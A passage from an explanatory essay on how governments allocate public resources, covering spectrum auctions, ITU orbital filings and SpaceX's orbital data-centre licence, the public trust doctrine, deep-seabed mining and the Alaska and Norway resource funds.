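| Dutch 3G, July 2000 | 5 | About €2.7 billion |
| Swiss 3G, December 2000 | 4 | About 205 million francs |
| US C-band, December 2020 to February 2021 | 5,684 | About $81 billion |
| US AWS-3, June 2026 | 200 | $3.57 billion |

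Britain had four mobile operators and offered five licences, one of them reserved for a newcomer. Thirteen companies bid, and the government raised about £380 per resident. The Netherlands also offered five licences but already had five operators, so newcomers had little hope of winning and most stayed away. It raised about €170 per resident. In Switzerland only four bidders remained for four licences when the sale opened, and the government got little more than the minimum price. Falling telecoms shares also played a part that year, but they can't explain all the differences, because Germany raised about €50 billion in August, after the weak Dutch sale.

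The 1995 sale put licences to use quickly. Sprint won 29 of the 51 regions, covering 147 million people, and had begun service by the end of the year. After the earlier cellular lotteries, by contrast, companies had spent years buying up scattered licences. Brokers' fees came to an estimated $190 million in 1991 alone. Average revenue per minute of mobile calls fell from more than 50 cents before the 1995 sale to 6.4 cents in 2007. Much of that fall came from new competitors and more spectrum, which the government could have provided without an auction. The auction itself contributed by getting the licences to working companies sooner.

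### NextWave and the cost of selling on credit

In 1996 the FCC reserved a set of mobile licences for small businesses. Winners could pay over ten years at about 6.5 percent interest, with only the interest due for the first four years. Borrowing elsewhere would have cost them about 14 percent. The winning bids were more than twice the previous year's prices, even after subtracting the discounts.

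Credit encouraged high bids because a winner could pay a little, wait to see what the licence was worth, and go bankrupt if it was worth less than the remaining debt. Suppose a licence is equally likely to be worth 160 or 40. A buyer who must pay in full will bid no more than the average, 100, but one who can put down 10 and walk away may bid up to 150. At that price, the buyer gains 10 if the licence is worth 160 and loses only the deposit of 10 if it is worth 40.

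The largest winner, NextWave, bid $4.8 billion, received its licences before it had paid in full, and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC cancelled the licences for non-payment and auctioned them again in 2001. But in January 2003 the Supreme Court ruled, eight to one, that bankruptcy law barred the FCC from cancelling a bankrupt company's licences merely because the company had failed to pay a debt that bankruptcy could discharge. NextWave settled in 2004, paying about $1.6 billion in total and returning some of its licences.

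Much of the spectrum in that sale, and in a similar one the next year, went largely unused until about 2005. Thomas Hazlett and Roberto Muñoz estimated in 2009 that this cost the economy at least $65 billion, mainly because phone companies had less spectrum and so charged higher prices. FCC auctions raised $52.6 billion from 1994 to 2008. By a common rule of thumb, each dollar of auction revenue saves the economy about 33 cents by replacing a dollar of taxes that discourage work and investment, for a total benefit of about $17 billion. If the NextWave affair counts as a cost of auctions, that cost could be several times the benefit. But the losses came from selling on credit to weak companies, which an auction doesn't require.

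### Why a delay can cost more than a low price

Hazlett and Muñoz concluded more broadly that auction revenue is small compared with what customers gain. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between what a service is worth to people and what they pay for it. American mobile customers were gaining more than $150 billion a year, nearly three times what the FCC had raised in all its auctions up to 2008.

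Suppose a government could sell some frequencies for 10 now or 14 in two years, and the new service would give customers a surplus of 20 a year. Waiting would raise 4 more but cost customers 40. Most of the extra 4 would also be no gain to the country, because it would come from the buyers. If each extra dollar of revenue saves the country 33 cents by allowing lower taxes, the gain is about 1.3.

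Governments have made this trade. In 2001 the Bush administration postponed mobile auctions, partly because it expected better prices later. Hazlett and colleagues report that the FCC released no new mobile spectrum between 1996 and 2005. The $150 billion covers all mobile service, and one more block of spectrum would have added only a fraction of it. But that fraction only has to exceed the small saving in taxes for the case against waiting to hold.

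Auctions may also make governments slower to open new bands. Under the old hearings, a company that persuaded the FCC to open a band for a new service could expect to be near the front of the queue for a licence. Now rivals can outbid that company once the band is open, so it has less reason to try to persuade the FCC.

### The lapse of 2023 and the sales since

In 2023 Congress let the FCC's authority to hold auctions expire. While the authority was lapsed, Congress allowed one sale, of licences in a group of mobile bands known as AWS-3. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act restored the authority in July 2025 and requires the FCC to sell at least 800 megahertz of spectrum by 2034 (Neenan, 2026, *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion*).

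That sale ran for 72 rounds, from 2 to 23 June 2026. Seven of the 17 qualified bidders won all 200 licences for $3.57 billion, according to the FCC's *Public Reporting System*. Telecompetitor's *FCC's AWS-3 spectrum auction* traces the licences to a 2014 sale in which winners defaulted or bidders withdrew. The FCC had therefore held the frequencies for more than a decade. Up to $3.3 billion of the proceeds will reimburse operators that had to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE (Fierce Network's *AWS-3 auction concludes, topping $3.5B*).

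The FCC will begin selling 160 megahertz of the upper C-band on 27 April 2027 and aims to finish by the legal deadline of 4 July. The new block will adjoin the 280 megahertz sold in 2021, giving operators 440 continuous megahertz (Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*). Congress extended auctions to new commercial broadcasting licences, including those for radio, in 1997. In February 2027 the FCC will auction 132 permits for FM stations in simultaneous rounds, with a 20 percent penalty for winners who default (Lerman Senter's *FCC Sets Procedures, Dates, and Minimum Bids for Full Power FM Auction*).

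### The seller has to control the right

*The Assignment of Property Rights on the Western Frontier* (Libecap, 2006) finds that auctions work best when a resource is valuable and unclaimed. The government also has to be able to measure what it is selling and keep others out. ICANN could auction .web because nobody could use the ending until ICANN added it to the root. Congress would have found it much harder to auction California's gold claims in 1850 because tens of thousands of miners were already digging.

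A resource that already has users can sometimes still be auctioned, but those users have to be relocated. Satellite companies already use the upper C-band, and the current users estimate that relocating will cost $4.33 billion (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule*). The FCC (2026) expects the sale to raise well over its budget for the transition. The finances were less simple in 2017, when the FCC had to buy frequencies back from television stations before it could resell them.

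Most compute fails Libecap's test, because companies already own the chips. A government could auction time on its own supercomputer, or sites for data centres on public land. To auction private computing capacity, it would first have to buy it or pass a law requiring a permit to use it.

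## Orbital positions: filing claims to what no state may own

No state may own an orbit, so none can sell one outright, but governments still control who uses orbits, mainly through an international register of radio frequencies. Brazil has auctioned the right to use positions it holds in that register. The United States gives such rights away, because in 2000 Congress barred the FCC from auctioning orbital positions or frequencies used for international satellite services.

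### Why orbits are scarce

A satellite 35,786 km above the equator circles the Earth in the time the Earth takes to turn once, so it seems to stand still from the ground and a dish can point at it without moving. There is only one such ring, called the geostationary orbit. It is about 265,000 km around, which leaves plenty of physical room, but radio interference limits how many satellites can use it. If two satellites use the same frequencies over the same region, a dish has to be able to distinguish between them, so regulators have often kept them about two degrees apart. That allows 180 positions for each set of frequencies, and more than half of them are below the horizon from any given country.

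Low orbits lie between a few hundred and about 2,000 km above Earth. A satellite there crosses the sky in minutes, so continuous service requires a fleet. Fleets compete for frequencies, and their satellites can collide at up to about 15 km per second. Debris below 600 km normally falls back to Earth within several years, but at 800 km it can stay in orbit for centuries.

### What the treaties forbid

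Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 declares outer space "not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty". It also bars appropriation by use or occupation, which rules out first possession. Article I leaves every state free to use space. The treaty covers private companies less directly. Article VI requires each state to authorise and supervise its companies' activities in space, and most space lawyers conclude that a government cannot give a company a title it may not hold itself. Ownership of minerals is more disputed. A 2015 American law lets citizens own what they extract from an asteroid but disclaims sovereignty over the asteroid, which remains unowned.

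The second legal text is the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio. Article 44 calls frequencies and their associated orbits "limited natural resources". Members must use them efficiently, so that countries can have equitable access, and must take account of the needs of developing countries. The article does not say what share is equitable, and in practice the ITU's filing procedure largely determines that.

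### How a filing works

A company cannot file with the ITU. It has to persuade a government to file for it, and the claim then goes through five steps:

1. Request: the government sends the ITU the planned orbit, frequencies, power and coverage. The date on which the ITU receives a complete request sets the claim's priority.
2. Publication: the ITU checks the request and publishes it. Other governments usually have four months to say that it could affect their systems.
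3. Coordination: the later filer negotiates with the earlier ones over power, coverage or frequencies.
4. Bringing into use: a satellite able to use the frequencies must be in place within seven years of the request, and must stay there for 90 days.
5. Recording: the government notifies the ITU of the final details, and the ITU enters them in its Master International Frequency Register.

Suppose France files for a geostationary position in March 2027 and Brazil files for one a degree away in June. Brazil has to seek France's agreement, even if the Brazilian satellite is ready first. If the two cannot agree, the ITU may still record Brazil's claim on condition that the Brazilian satellite causes no harmful interference to the French system. France therefore has the better bargaining position, but not an absolute veto. If no French satellite is in place by March 2034, the French claim lapses.

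An entry in the register obliges other governments not to interfere with the satellite system, but it does not make the position anyone's property. The holder can still keep its priority for decades by replacing old satellites with new ones. The ITU charges processing fees but no rent. It has no power to fine anyone or switch off a satellite, so a government whose rights are infringed has to negotiate.

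### The equator, Tonga and paper satellites

First-come filing favoured countries that already had rockets and money. In December 1976 a group of equatorial countries, including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya, objected in the Bogotá Declaration and claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above their territory. They argued that the orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity and that no treaty had defined where outer space begins, so Article II need not cover the orbit.

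This was an argument from accession, since it tied ownership of the orbit to ownership of the land below. The link is weak, because the whole Earth's gravity keeps a satellite in orbit, and a satellite above Ecuador stays there only because it is moving at about 3 km per second. Other states rejected the claim, and none of the claimants could enforce it. Colombia still lists its segment of the orbit as national territory in its 1991 constitution.

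The complaint about fairness had more effect than the claim to territory. In 1982 ITU members added the "geographical situation of particular countries" to the factors considered in providing equitable access. In 1988 they adopted a plan that reserved at least one geostationary position, with a set amount of spectrum, for every member country. A similar plan already covered satellite broadcasting in much of the world. The plans apply only to certain frequencies, and countries still file for the rest on a first-come basis.

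A reserved position costs a poor country nothing to keep, but it may stay empty for decades when another operator could use it. Without the reservation, the country might find every good position taken by the time it could afford a satellite. Leasing could partly solve this, since the country would collect rent while another operator provided the service. But the reserved rights mostly cover only the country's own territory, which limits what a foreign operator would pay for them.

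Tonga used ordinary filings to collect rent. In the late 1980s the Pacific kingdom, which had about 100,000 people and no satellites, filed for 16 orbital positions. Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that then carried much of the world's satellite traffic, objected that Tonga was speculating. Tonga gave up all but six of the claims and offered those to foreign operators for about $2 million a year each. In 1993 an Indonesian company moved a satellite into a position Tonga claimed, and the two countries had to negotiate a settlement. Anguilla is better placed with its .ai internet domain, because nobody can use the domain without going through Anguilla's registry.

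Tonga had found customers, but many other governments filed for systems that nobody was likely to build, which became known as paper satellites. Filing was cheap and an early date could be worth a lot, so the register filled with claims that later applicants had to negotiate around. In 1997 the ITU began requiring governments to name a satellite's manufacturer and launch provider, and it later charged fees for processing filings.

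For years an operator could also bring a filing for thousands of satellites into use by launching just one. In 2019 ITU members adopted milestones for constellations in the main commercial frequency bands. After the seven years allowed for the first satellite, an operator must have 10 percent of its fleet in place within two more years, 50 percent within five and all of it within seven. An operator that misses a milestone loses part of its claim. If it filed for 10,000 satellites and has 400 in place at the first milestone, it can keep a claim to no more than 4,000, ten times the number in place.

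The milestones have not stopped enormous filings. Rwanda filed for about 327,000 satellites in 2021. In December 2025 China filed for two constellations of 96,714 satellites each, or 193,428 in total. On the ITU's schedule, China would need about 19,300 of them in orbit by the end of 2034 and all of them by the end of 2039. SpaceX, which has the largest fleet in the world, now has just over 11,000 satellites in orbit, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*. China may intend to build only part of what it filed for. Filing for too many carries little risk, because a state that falls short loses only its claim to the satellites it never built, and the early filing date protects those it does launch.

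### SpaceX asks for a million

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to operate up to one million satellites as data centres in low orbit. An operator needs a national licence as well as an ITU filing, and the FCC issues licences to American companies. The satellites would run AI computing on solar power and pass data to one another by laser. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company asked to use two radio bands on a "non-interference, unprotected basis", which means it would have to avoid interfering with other users and would have no protection from interference by them.

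The company asked the FCC to waive three main rules, as well as some details on a standard form:

- A processing round groups applications that arrive in the same window, so that the applicants can share frequencies.
- Deployment milestones make an operator launch its satellites by set dates.
- A surety bond makes an operator forfeit money if it fails to deploy.

The FCC introduced processing rounds for constellations because it feared that first-come licensing would shut out later companies. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX argues that this reason did not apply to its system, which would use radio only as a backup for commands and troubleshooting and so could not keep anyone else out of the band. In another filing, SpaceX said that normally none of its satellites would be transmitting by radio.

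Amazon, which is building a rival internet constellation, opposed the processing-round and bond waivers. It called the plan speculative and accused SpaceX of warehousing, or holding rights to keep them from others. It also argued that a "wall of satellites" would get in the way of other companies' launches. SpaceX found it contradictory to call a plan both unlikely to happen and bad for competition. But the two complaints are compatible, because a claim that nobody uses can still deter others, as paper satellites do. Amazon's complaint was stronger about the orbits themselves than about the radio rights, since an unprotected radio right gives its holder very little to hoard.

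The satellite operator Viasat warned of interference and collisions. SpaceX answered that Viasat had wrongly assumed every satellite would transmit by radio all the time. The American Astronomical Society feared that stray radio emissions and reflected sunlight would spoil observations. SpaceX promised to aim for satellites too faint to see easily even in the darkest skies, and argued that the FCC had no authority to regulate their brightness.

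SpaceX also cited Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which bans states from owning space, in arguing for less regulation. It argued that satellites operate outside American territory and that the main US environmental review law therefore does not cover them.

### What the FCC granted

On 25 November 2026, the FCC approved the system, which SpaceX calls Starmind, and denied the petitions from Amazon, Viasat and the astronomers. The main source for the bond and debris terms below is *Starmind* (Canales, 2026). Canales used to work for Viasat.

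| SpaceX's request | What the FCC did |
|---|---|
| No processing round | Licensed the system outside a round |
| No deployment milestones | Set four deadlines, from 2033 to 2040 |
| No surety bond | Required none, under new rules that exempt systems outside a round |
| Orbits from 500 to 2,000 km | Approved six shells from 500 to 1,002 km |
| Permission to leave some dead satellites in high orbits or orbits around the Sun | Deferred the decision |

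SpaceX therefore got two of its three main waivers in substance. On milestones, it got a long timetable that requires one satellite operating by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full constellation by 2040. These deadlines follow the ITU's intervals of seven years for the first satellite, then two, five and seven years after that for the later milestones. Amazon's 2020 licence came under an older FCC rule that required half the fleet within six years. Under that rule, SpaceX would have had to launch 500,000 satellites by November 2032, a year before its first deadline under the current timetable.

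The later deadlines are demanding. Reaching 100,000 satellites by 2035 would mean launching about 11,000 a year from now on, roughly as many as SpaceX's present fleet. Canales estimates that regulators have approved or cleared about 145 launches a year of Starship, the company's largest rocket. SpaceX's target for orbital computing would take thousands of launches a year.

The FCC does not always enforce its deadlines. Amazon was supposed to have half of its 3,232 satellites in orbit by 30 July 2026. In March SpaceX counted only 180 launched. The FCC waived the deadline in June but imposed what Space Daily's *The FCC just gave Amazon a pass on its Kuiper deadline* (2026) describes as a 20-month spectrum penalty. When a regulator can move a deadline, the deadline is partly a chance to set new terms, and SpaceX may be in Amazon's position in 2035.

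The FCC responded to the complaints about interference by imposing conditions. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that SpaceX may use radio only for backup and emergency commands, must coordinate with existing and future satellite operators, and must stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference. The FCC also halved one of the two bands SpaceX had requested. The licence lasts 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works.

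The FCC treated most of the other objections as outside its job. It declined to do an environmental review and, as Canales reports, to judge whether orbital data centres could make money. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that the FCC also placed effects on astronomy outside its jurisdiction. The astronomers replied that no other licensing agency can consider those effects. SpaceX is right that the aviation regulator reviews launches, but that still leaves no agency responsible for the brightness of a million satellites.

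### Can a satellite with no protected rights keep others out?

Everything SpaceX gave up concerned radio. A constellation that communicates by laser hardly needs protected frequencies, and the ITU's procedure does not cover lasers. But its satellites still take up room in orbit. The FCC had proposed dropping the bond for systems unlikely to cause "material preclusion of other systems in terms of resources". Whether Starmind qualifies depends on whether orbits count as resources.

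SpaceX told the FCC that it had never claimed exclusive use of any orbit. It calculated that the constellation would fill only 0.005 percent of the space between 500 and 2,000 km, leaving room for several systems of similar size. It got this figure by adding up the volumes of one-kilometre-wide tubes drawn around each of the 1,544 rings in a sample layout. The arithmetic is correct, but volume is the wrong measure because a newcomer must also be able to cross the rings safely.

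In that layout, 22 of the rings lie between 707 and 744 km up and pass close to the poles. Each holds 11,131 satellites. A ring at that height is about 44,600 km around, so the satellites would be 4 km apart. They would travel at 7.5 km per second, so one would pass any given point about every half second. A newcomer at the same height whose path crossed the ring would have to pass between these satellites about 29 times a day, so it would be more sensible to fly at another height. Counting the full bands of altitude the layout spans, instead of only the tubes, raises the constellation's share from 0.005 percent to about 7 percent.

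Even 7 percent leaves most of low orbit open, which supports SpaceX's claim that competitors could find room. But the remaining orbits are not equally good. Much of the layout uses orbits that follow the line between day and night, where solar panels get almost continuous sunlight. Smith notes that nine companies plan orbital data centres to use that sunlight, so they will tend to want the same orbits. Higher orbits are emptier, but debris there takes far longer to come down.

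No binding rule decides which of two working satellites must move. An operator with 10,000 satellites already in place has an advantage even without one, because a newcomer has to plan around them and show its own regulator that it can avoid them. Amazon seems to have understood this when it asked the FCC to keep SpaceX's internet satellites at or below 580 km, clear of its own. Blue Origin, a rocket company with the same founder, asked the FCC to state in the Starmind licence that the licence gave no rights to particular shells. SpaceX called that a truism, which it is as a statement of law, but including it would not make the shells any easier to enter once they were full.

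The risk of exclusion is therefore real, but no Starmind satellite has flown yet, and a small pilot fleet would keep hardly anyone out. Requiring the bond would not have changed much, because the older rules capped it at $5 million, which is $5 per planned satellite. The FCC has more control through its condition on debris. It accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 km, and SpaceX plans to put nearly all of them higher. The company still has to satisfy the FCC about those satellites, and the FCC could use that decision to limit how many go into the most useful orbits.

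Other countries have less control. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with due regard for each other's interests, and a government that expects harmful interference with its own activities may ask for consultations, but it cannot use the treaty to force a satellite to move.

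## Public trust, common heritage and resource funds

The Outer Space Treaty says that countries should use space for everyone's benefit, but it sets up nobody to collect or share what an orbit earns. Rules for some other public resources are more specific. People often run three of them together:

| | Public trust | Common heritage | Resource fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the resource | A state, as trustee | Humanity, through an international body | A state, as an ordinary owner |
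| Can the holder sell it? | Not as a whole | No | Yes |
| What the public gets | Use of it, such as sailing and fishing | A share of the benefits, on paper | Money, now or later |
| Who enforces this | Courts | Treaty members | Voters, and courts where a constitution requires saving |

Someone who says that AI belongs to everyone may mean that governments must keep some control of it, that all countries should share the proceeds, or only that a government should own some stock. Each claim has a different basis in law.

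### The Chicago lakebed

In April 1869 the Illinois legislature granted the Illinois Central Railroad the bed of Lake Michigan off central Chicago, extending a mile beyond the company's tracks and breakwater. The grant covered more than 1,000 acres, including the whole outer harbour. Legislators had started with a bill to help the city enlarge its harbour, but made the railroad the recipient before passing it. The railroad could not sell the land, but it could lease it indefinitely, and it owed the state a percentage of the revenue from the land. The legislature repealed the grant in 1873.

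The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the repeal in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), by four votes to three. Justice Stephen Field wrote that a state holds the bed of a navigable lake in trust, so that people can sail, trade and fish there. The state may grant parcels for wharves, or parcels whose loss does not substantially harm the rest, but it may not give up control of a whole harbour, and any grant that does so is "necessarily revocable". Field admitted that he could cite no earlier case striking down such a grant, and thought nobody had let a private company take over a great city's harbour before.

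Field argued that one legislature cannot sell its successors' power to make decisions about something whose needs will change. The three dissenters would have let the grant stand and left the state to regulate the harbour or buy the land back. Under Field's rule, Illinois instead recovered the lakebed without paying for it, although he thought a state might owe something for improvements. The railroad kept its tracks, and could keep piers in front of its own shore lots if they did not reach too far into the lake.

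Kearney and Merrill (2004), in *The Origins of the American Public Trust Doctrine*, call the doctrine a "judicially enforced inalienability rule", meaning that judges stop the owner from selling. The doctrine does not cover everything a government owns. Field contrasted the lakebed with federal land open to settlement and sale, so his reasoning gave Congress no basis for taking back a homestead or a mining patent.

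### Mono Lake

The early cases mostly protected navigation, commerce and fishing. In *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law* (1970), the law professor Joseph Sax proposed a much wider role for the doctrine. Citizens had begun suing the agencies that were supposed to protect the public, over matters such as parkland, highways and offshore oil leases. Sax thought officials tended to favour small, organised interests over a large, unorganised public. He wanted judges to be sceptical whenever a government moved a resource from free public use to a narrower private one. Judges could often send the decision back to the legislature to make openly, which partly answers the worry about judges overruling elected officials.

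California's courts went furthest in this direction, even though the state allocated water by first possession. Gold miners had established that whoever first diverted a stream had the first right to its water, and the state later turned that custom into a permit system. In 1940 Los Angeles obtained permits to take nearly all the water from four of the five streams that feed Mono Lake, near Yosemite. Local people protested, but the state water board replied that there was "apparently nothing that this office can do", because the law ranked household use above all others.

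By October 1979 Mono Lake had dropped 43 feet and shrunk from 85 square miles to about 60. One of its two main islands had become a peninsula, which let coyotes reach the gulls' nests. In *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that nobody can acquire a vested right to divert water in a way that harms the public trust. The state must keep supervising the water it has allocated and may change an earlier decision, even one it made carefully.

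The streams were too small for boats, so the court had to explain why the public trust over navigable water covered them. It relied partly on an 1884 ruling against the Gold Run company, which was washing 600,000 cubic yards of sand and gravel a year into the American River. The 1884 judges stopped the dumping even though they knew this might end what remained of California's gold mining, and they rejected the defence that custom allowed the dumping.

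The court held that the state may allow harmful diversions when people need the water, but has to consider the harm first and avoid it where feasible. It did not accept the environmental groups' argument that the trust limited every water right from the beginning, which would have made much of California's water use unlawful. The court also held that the state could revisit Los Angeles's permits, but had to take into account the tunnels and power stations the city had built in reliance on them.

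The California Supreme Court left the allocation of Mono Lake's water to others, which took another 11 years. In 1994 the state water board limited Los Angeles's diversions until the lake rose to 6,391 feet above sea level, 18 feet above its 1979 level. Thirty years later the lake had still not reached that height. A power to revisit old rights is less useful if the damage takes decades to reverse.

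### How far the doctrine reaches

The public trust doctrine mainly covers navigable waters, the land beneath them and, in some states, the streams that feed them. It is largely state law, as the Supreme Court noted in a 2012 case about Montana's riverbeds, so its strength varies by state.

Young people suing over climate change have tried to extend the public trust doctrine to the atmosphere and to the federal government. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the attempt in 2014. Blumm and Schaffer (2015), in *The Federal Public Trust Doctrine*, object that the judges relied on Supreme Court remarks that were not needed to decide the earlier cases. Smith (2021), in *The Federal Public Trust Doctrine of Illinois Central*, reports that courts have split on whether the doctrine binds the federal government. In 2016, for example, a federal judge in Oregon let a similar claim proceed,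 partly because it involved coastal waters. But an appeals court ordered that case dismissed in 2020, ruling that judges could not supply the remedy, and the plaintiffs' last attempt to revive it failed in 2025. Blumm and Schaffer may have the better reading of the old cases, but no one has yet won a federal order with it.

### Could it cover something people made?

A thing made by people can be trust property. The Chicago ruling describes the city as holding its streets in trust for the public, under an Illinois statute on recorded street plans. Carol Rose, who explained possession as a way of communicating a claim, argued in 1986 that roads and waterways have something else in common. They are worth more when everyone can use them, because trade grows with the number of people it reaches, and a private owner could hold all those people to ransom. No court has adopted a general test for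 new resources, but a judge could assemble one from these sources:

- The government holds the resource and did not acquire it to sell.
- The public uses it in common, and it is most valuable when open to everyone.
- The proposed transfer would give a private party control of the whole, or would damage what remained.

A private data centre fails the first condition because no government ever held it, so declaring it trust property would look much more like a taking. A government supercomputer meets the first condition but meets the second less clearly, because an hour of processing that one researcher uses is not available to another. Public records seem a better candidate for trust property. If a government sold one AI company exclusive rights to a century of weather measurements, it would exclude everyone else from data they could all use without using it up.

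Even then, the doctrine would protect access but not income. California allowed oil drilling on trust land in 1928, as long as the derricks did not obstruct shipping. The Mono Lake court said that a state cannot free tidelands from the trust merely because a sale would raise tax revenue. Neither case requires a state to share revenue from trust land with its residents.

### The deep seabed

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind and sharing the money made from it. Parts of this seabed hold potato-sized nodules that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Pardo feared that the few countries able to collect them would claim the ocean floor for themselves.

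The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted the common heritage idea. It bars any state from claiming the international seabed, vests the rights to its minerals in humanity as a whole, and establishes the International Seabed Authority to act on humanity's behalf. A company that wants to mine nodules needs a government to sponsor it and must propose an area large enough for two mines, divided into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority picks one half and reserves it for developing countries or for a mining company of its own. If the applicant drew one half worth 60 and the other worth 40, it would expect to lose the 60, so it has a reason to divide the area evenly. This works less well if the applicant knows something about the site that the Authority doesn't.

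President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the Convention, mainly because of the seabed rules, and other industrial countries also stayed out. A second agreement in 1994 changed the rules to bring them in:

| | 1982 text | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Payments by miners | 5 percent of the minerals' value for ten years, then 12 percent, or a lower charge plus a share of profits | Rates to set later, in line with mines on land |
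| The Authority's own mining company | Members had to finance its first mine | Starts through joint ventures, with no duty to finance it |
| Technology | Miners had to make theirs available to that company | No compulsion |
| Output | Limits, to protect mines on land | No limits |

The Convention now has about 170 members. They kept the principle of sharing but lost the fixed rates that would have set how much was shared. Nobody has yet mined the international seabed commercially, so there have been no proceeds to share.

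### The American route around the treaty

The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved it or the Convention. American seabed mining falls under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which Congress described as temporary until a treaty took effect for the United States. The Act disclaims any American ownership of the seabed and treats mining there as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. Congress also set a small tax on the minerals to pay into a fund for international sharing, but the tax expired in 1990, before anyone had mined any.

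In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the Act. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days through its American subsidiary. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has since certified its exploration application, a step towards a licence. Conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026, alleging that NOAA had withheld documents that the public had a right to see, according to the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs, in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a permit to mine, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). A second company, Deep Sea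 Minerals, also plans to explore the Pacific seabed, and its application cleared an earlier stage in June, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026).

James (2026), in *A Vancouver Company’s Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, criticises the United States for letting companies bypass UN protections. The legality of this depends on whether the common heritage principle binds countries that never joined the Convention. Those who think it does can point out that President Richard Nixon used the phrase "common heritage" when he proposed a seabed treaty in 1970. American officials can answer that supporting a treaty in principle does not mean accepting the one other countries wrote. No court can easily settle the matter without American consent.

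An American permit would still be weaker than a mining patent on land. It keeps out other American companies but does not bind the Convention's members, who have agreed not to recognise seabed rights that anyone acquires outside the treaty. A company could therefore have difficulty refining its nodules in one of those countries.

The United States has much firmer control over the seabed in its own waters. In November 2026 it awarded its first exploration leases for deep-sea minerals there. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. The government is acting here as an ordinary landlord, and the rent goes to the American treasury.

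### Owning the oil before anyone pumps it

Alaska and Norway show what a landlord can do with that money. When Alaska became a state in 1959, Congress let it select more than 100 million acres of federal land but required it to lease the minerals rather than sell them. In 1968 oil companies found the huge Prudhoe Bay field on land the state had already selected. If Congress had let the state sell the minerals and it had done so, the royalties would have gone to the buyers. Alaska sold drilling leases for $900 million the next year and soon spent most of the money. That helped persuade voters to create a savings fund in 1976, before large-scale production began.

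The Alaskan constitution puts at least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties and lease payments into the Permanent Fund. A statute raises this to 50 percent for leases issued after 1979, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, which manages the fund. The first deposit, in 1977, was $734,000. The fund has since grown to $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026). Most of that growth came from investments.

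Norway claimed the minerals under its continental shelf in 1963, six years before an oil company found the first major field. It licenses companies to drill, holds direct stakes in many fields and owns about two-thirds of Equinor, the largest producer. In 1975, after oil prices jumped, the state raised its share by adding a special tax to the ordinary tax on profits, and the two taxes together now take 78 percent of profits.

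Such a tax need not stop companies from exploring if the state also bears the losses. Suppose the state takes 78 percent of the revenue and refunds 78 percent of the costs. A company that spends 100 and sells its oil for 150 keeps 11 of the 50 profit, but it put up only 22 of its own money. Its return is 50 percent with or without the tax. Norway's rules come fairly close to this. They also deal with the dry-hole problem, because the state pays most of the cost of failed wells.

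Norway made the first deposit in its oil fund in 1996, and by 2025 the fund held more than 20 trillion kroner (about $2 trillion). The government aims to spend no more than about 3 percent of the fund a year on average. This money goes into the national budget rather than directly to citizens.

AI companies do not extract anything from a deposit that the public already owns, so a government would have no royalty to collect until it created a new right to one. It could still tax their profits, as Norway taxes oil profits.

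### What Alaska's dividend does

Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children, since 1982. Its first plan would have given each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood, so someone who had lived there the whole time would have received $1,050 and a recent arrival $50. The US Supreme Court struck this down as unequal treatment, and the state paid everyone $1,000 instead.

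Economists have used Alaska's dividend to test whether unconditional money makes people work less. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had similar job markets before 1982. They found no effect on the overall share of people in work, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason is that people spend the money locally, which creates jobs and offsets any wish to work less. Andrew Bibler, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer looked at the months after each payment and found signs of both effects. They estimated that, on balance, an extra $1,000 per person shrinks the labour market by 0.8 percent over a year. The two results are fairly close, but neither provides much evidence about a payment large enough to live on.

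The evidence on poverty is simpler, because everyone receives the same dividend and it matters most to people with little other income. A family of five received more than $10,000 in 2015. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey, of the University of Alaska, estimated that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans a year out of poverty. Berman later found a large effect among rural Native families, though it had shrunk over time. Such estimates usually assume that people would earn the same without the dividend, an assumption that the research on work broadly supports.

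### Who decides how much

Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund, which the legislature may invest but not spend. It does not mention a dividend, which a statute sets at half of 21 percent of the fund's realised income over five years. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, facing a budget gap after oil prices fell, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The next year, the state's supreme court ruled that the formula does not bind the legislature, which must approve the dividend each year like any other spending.

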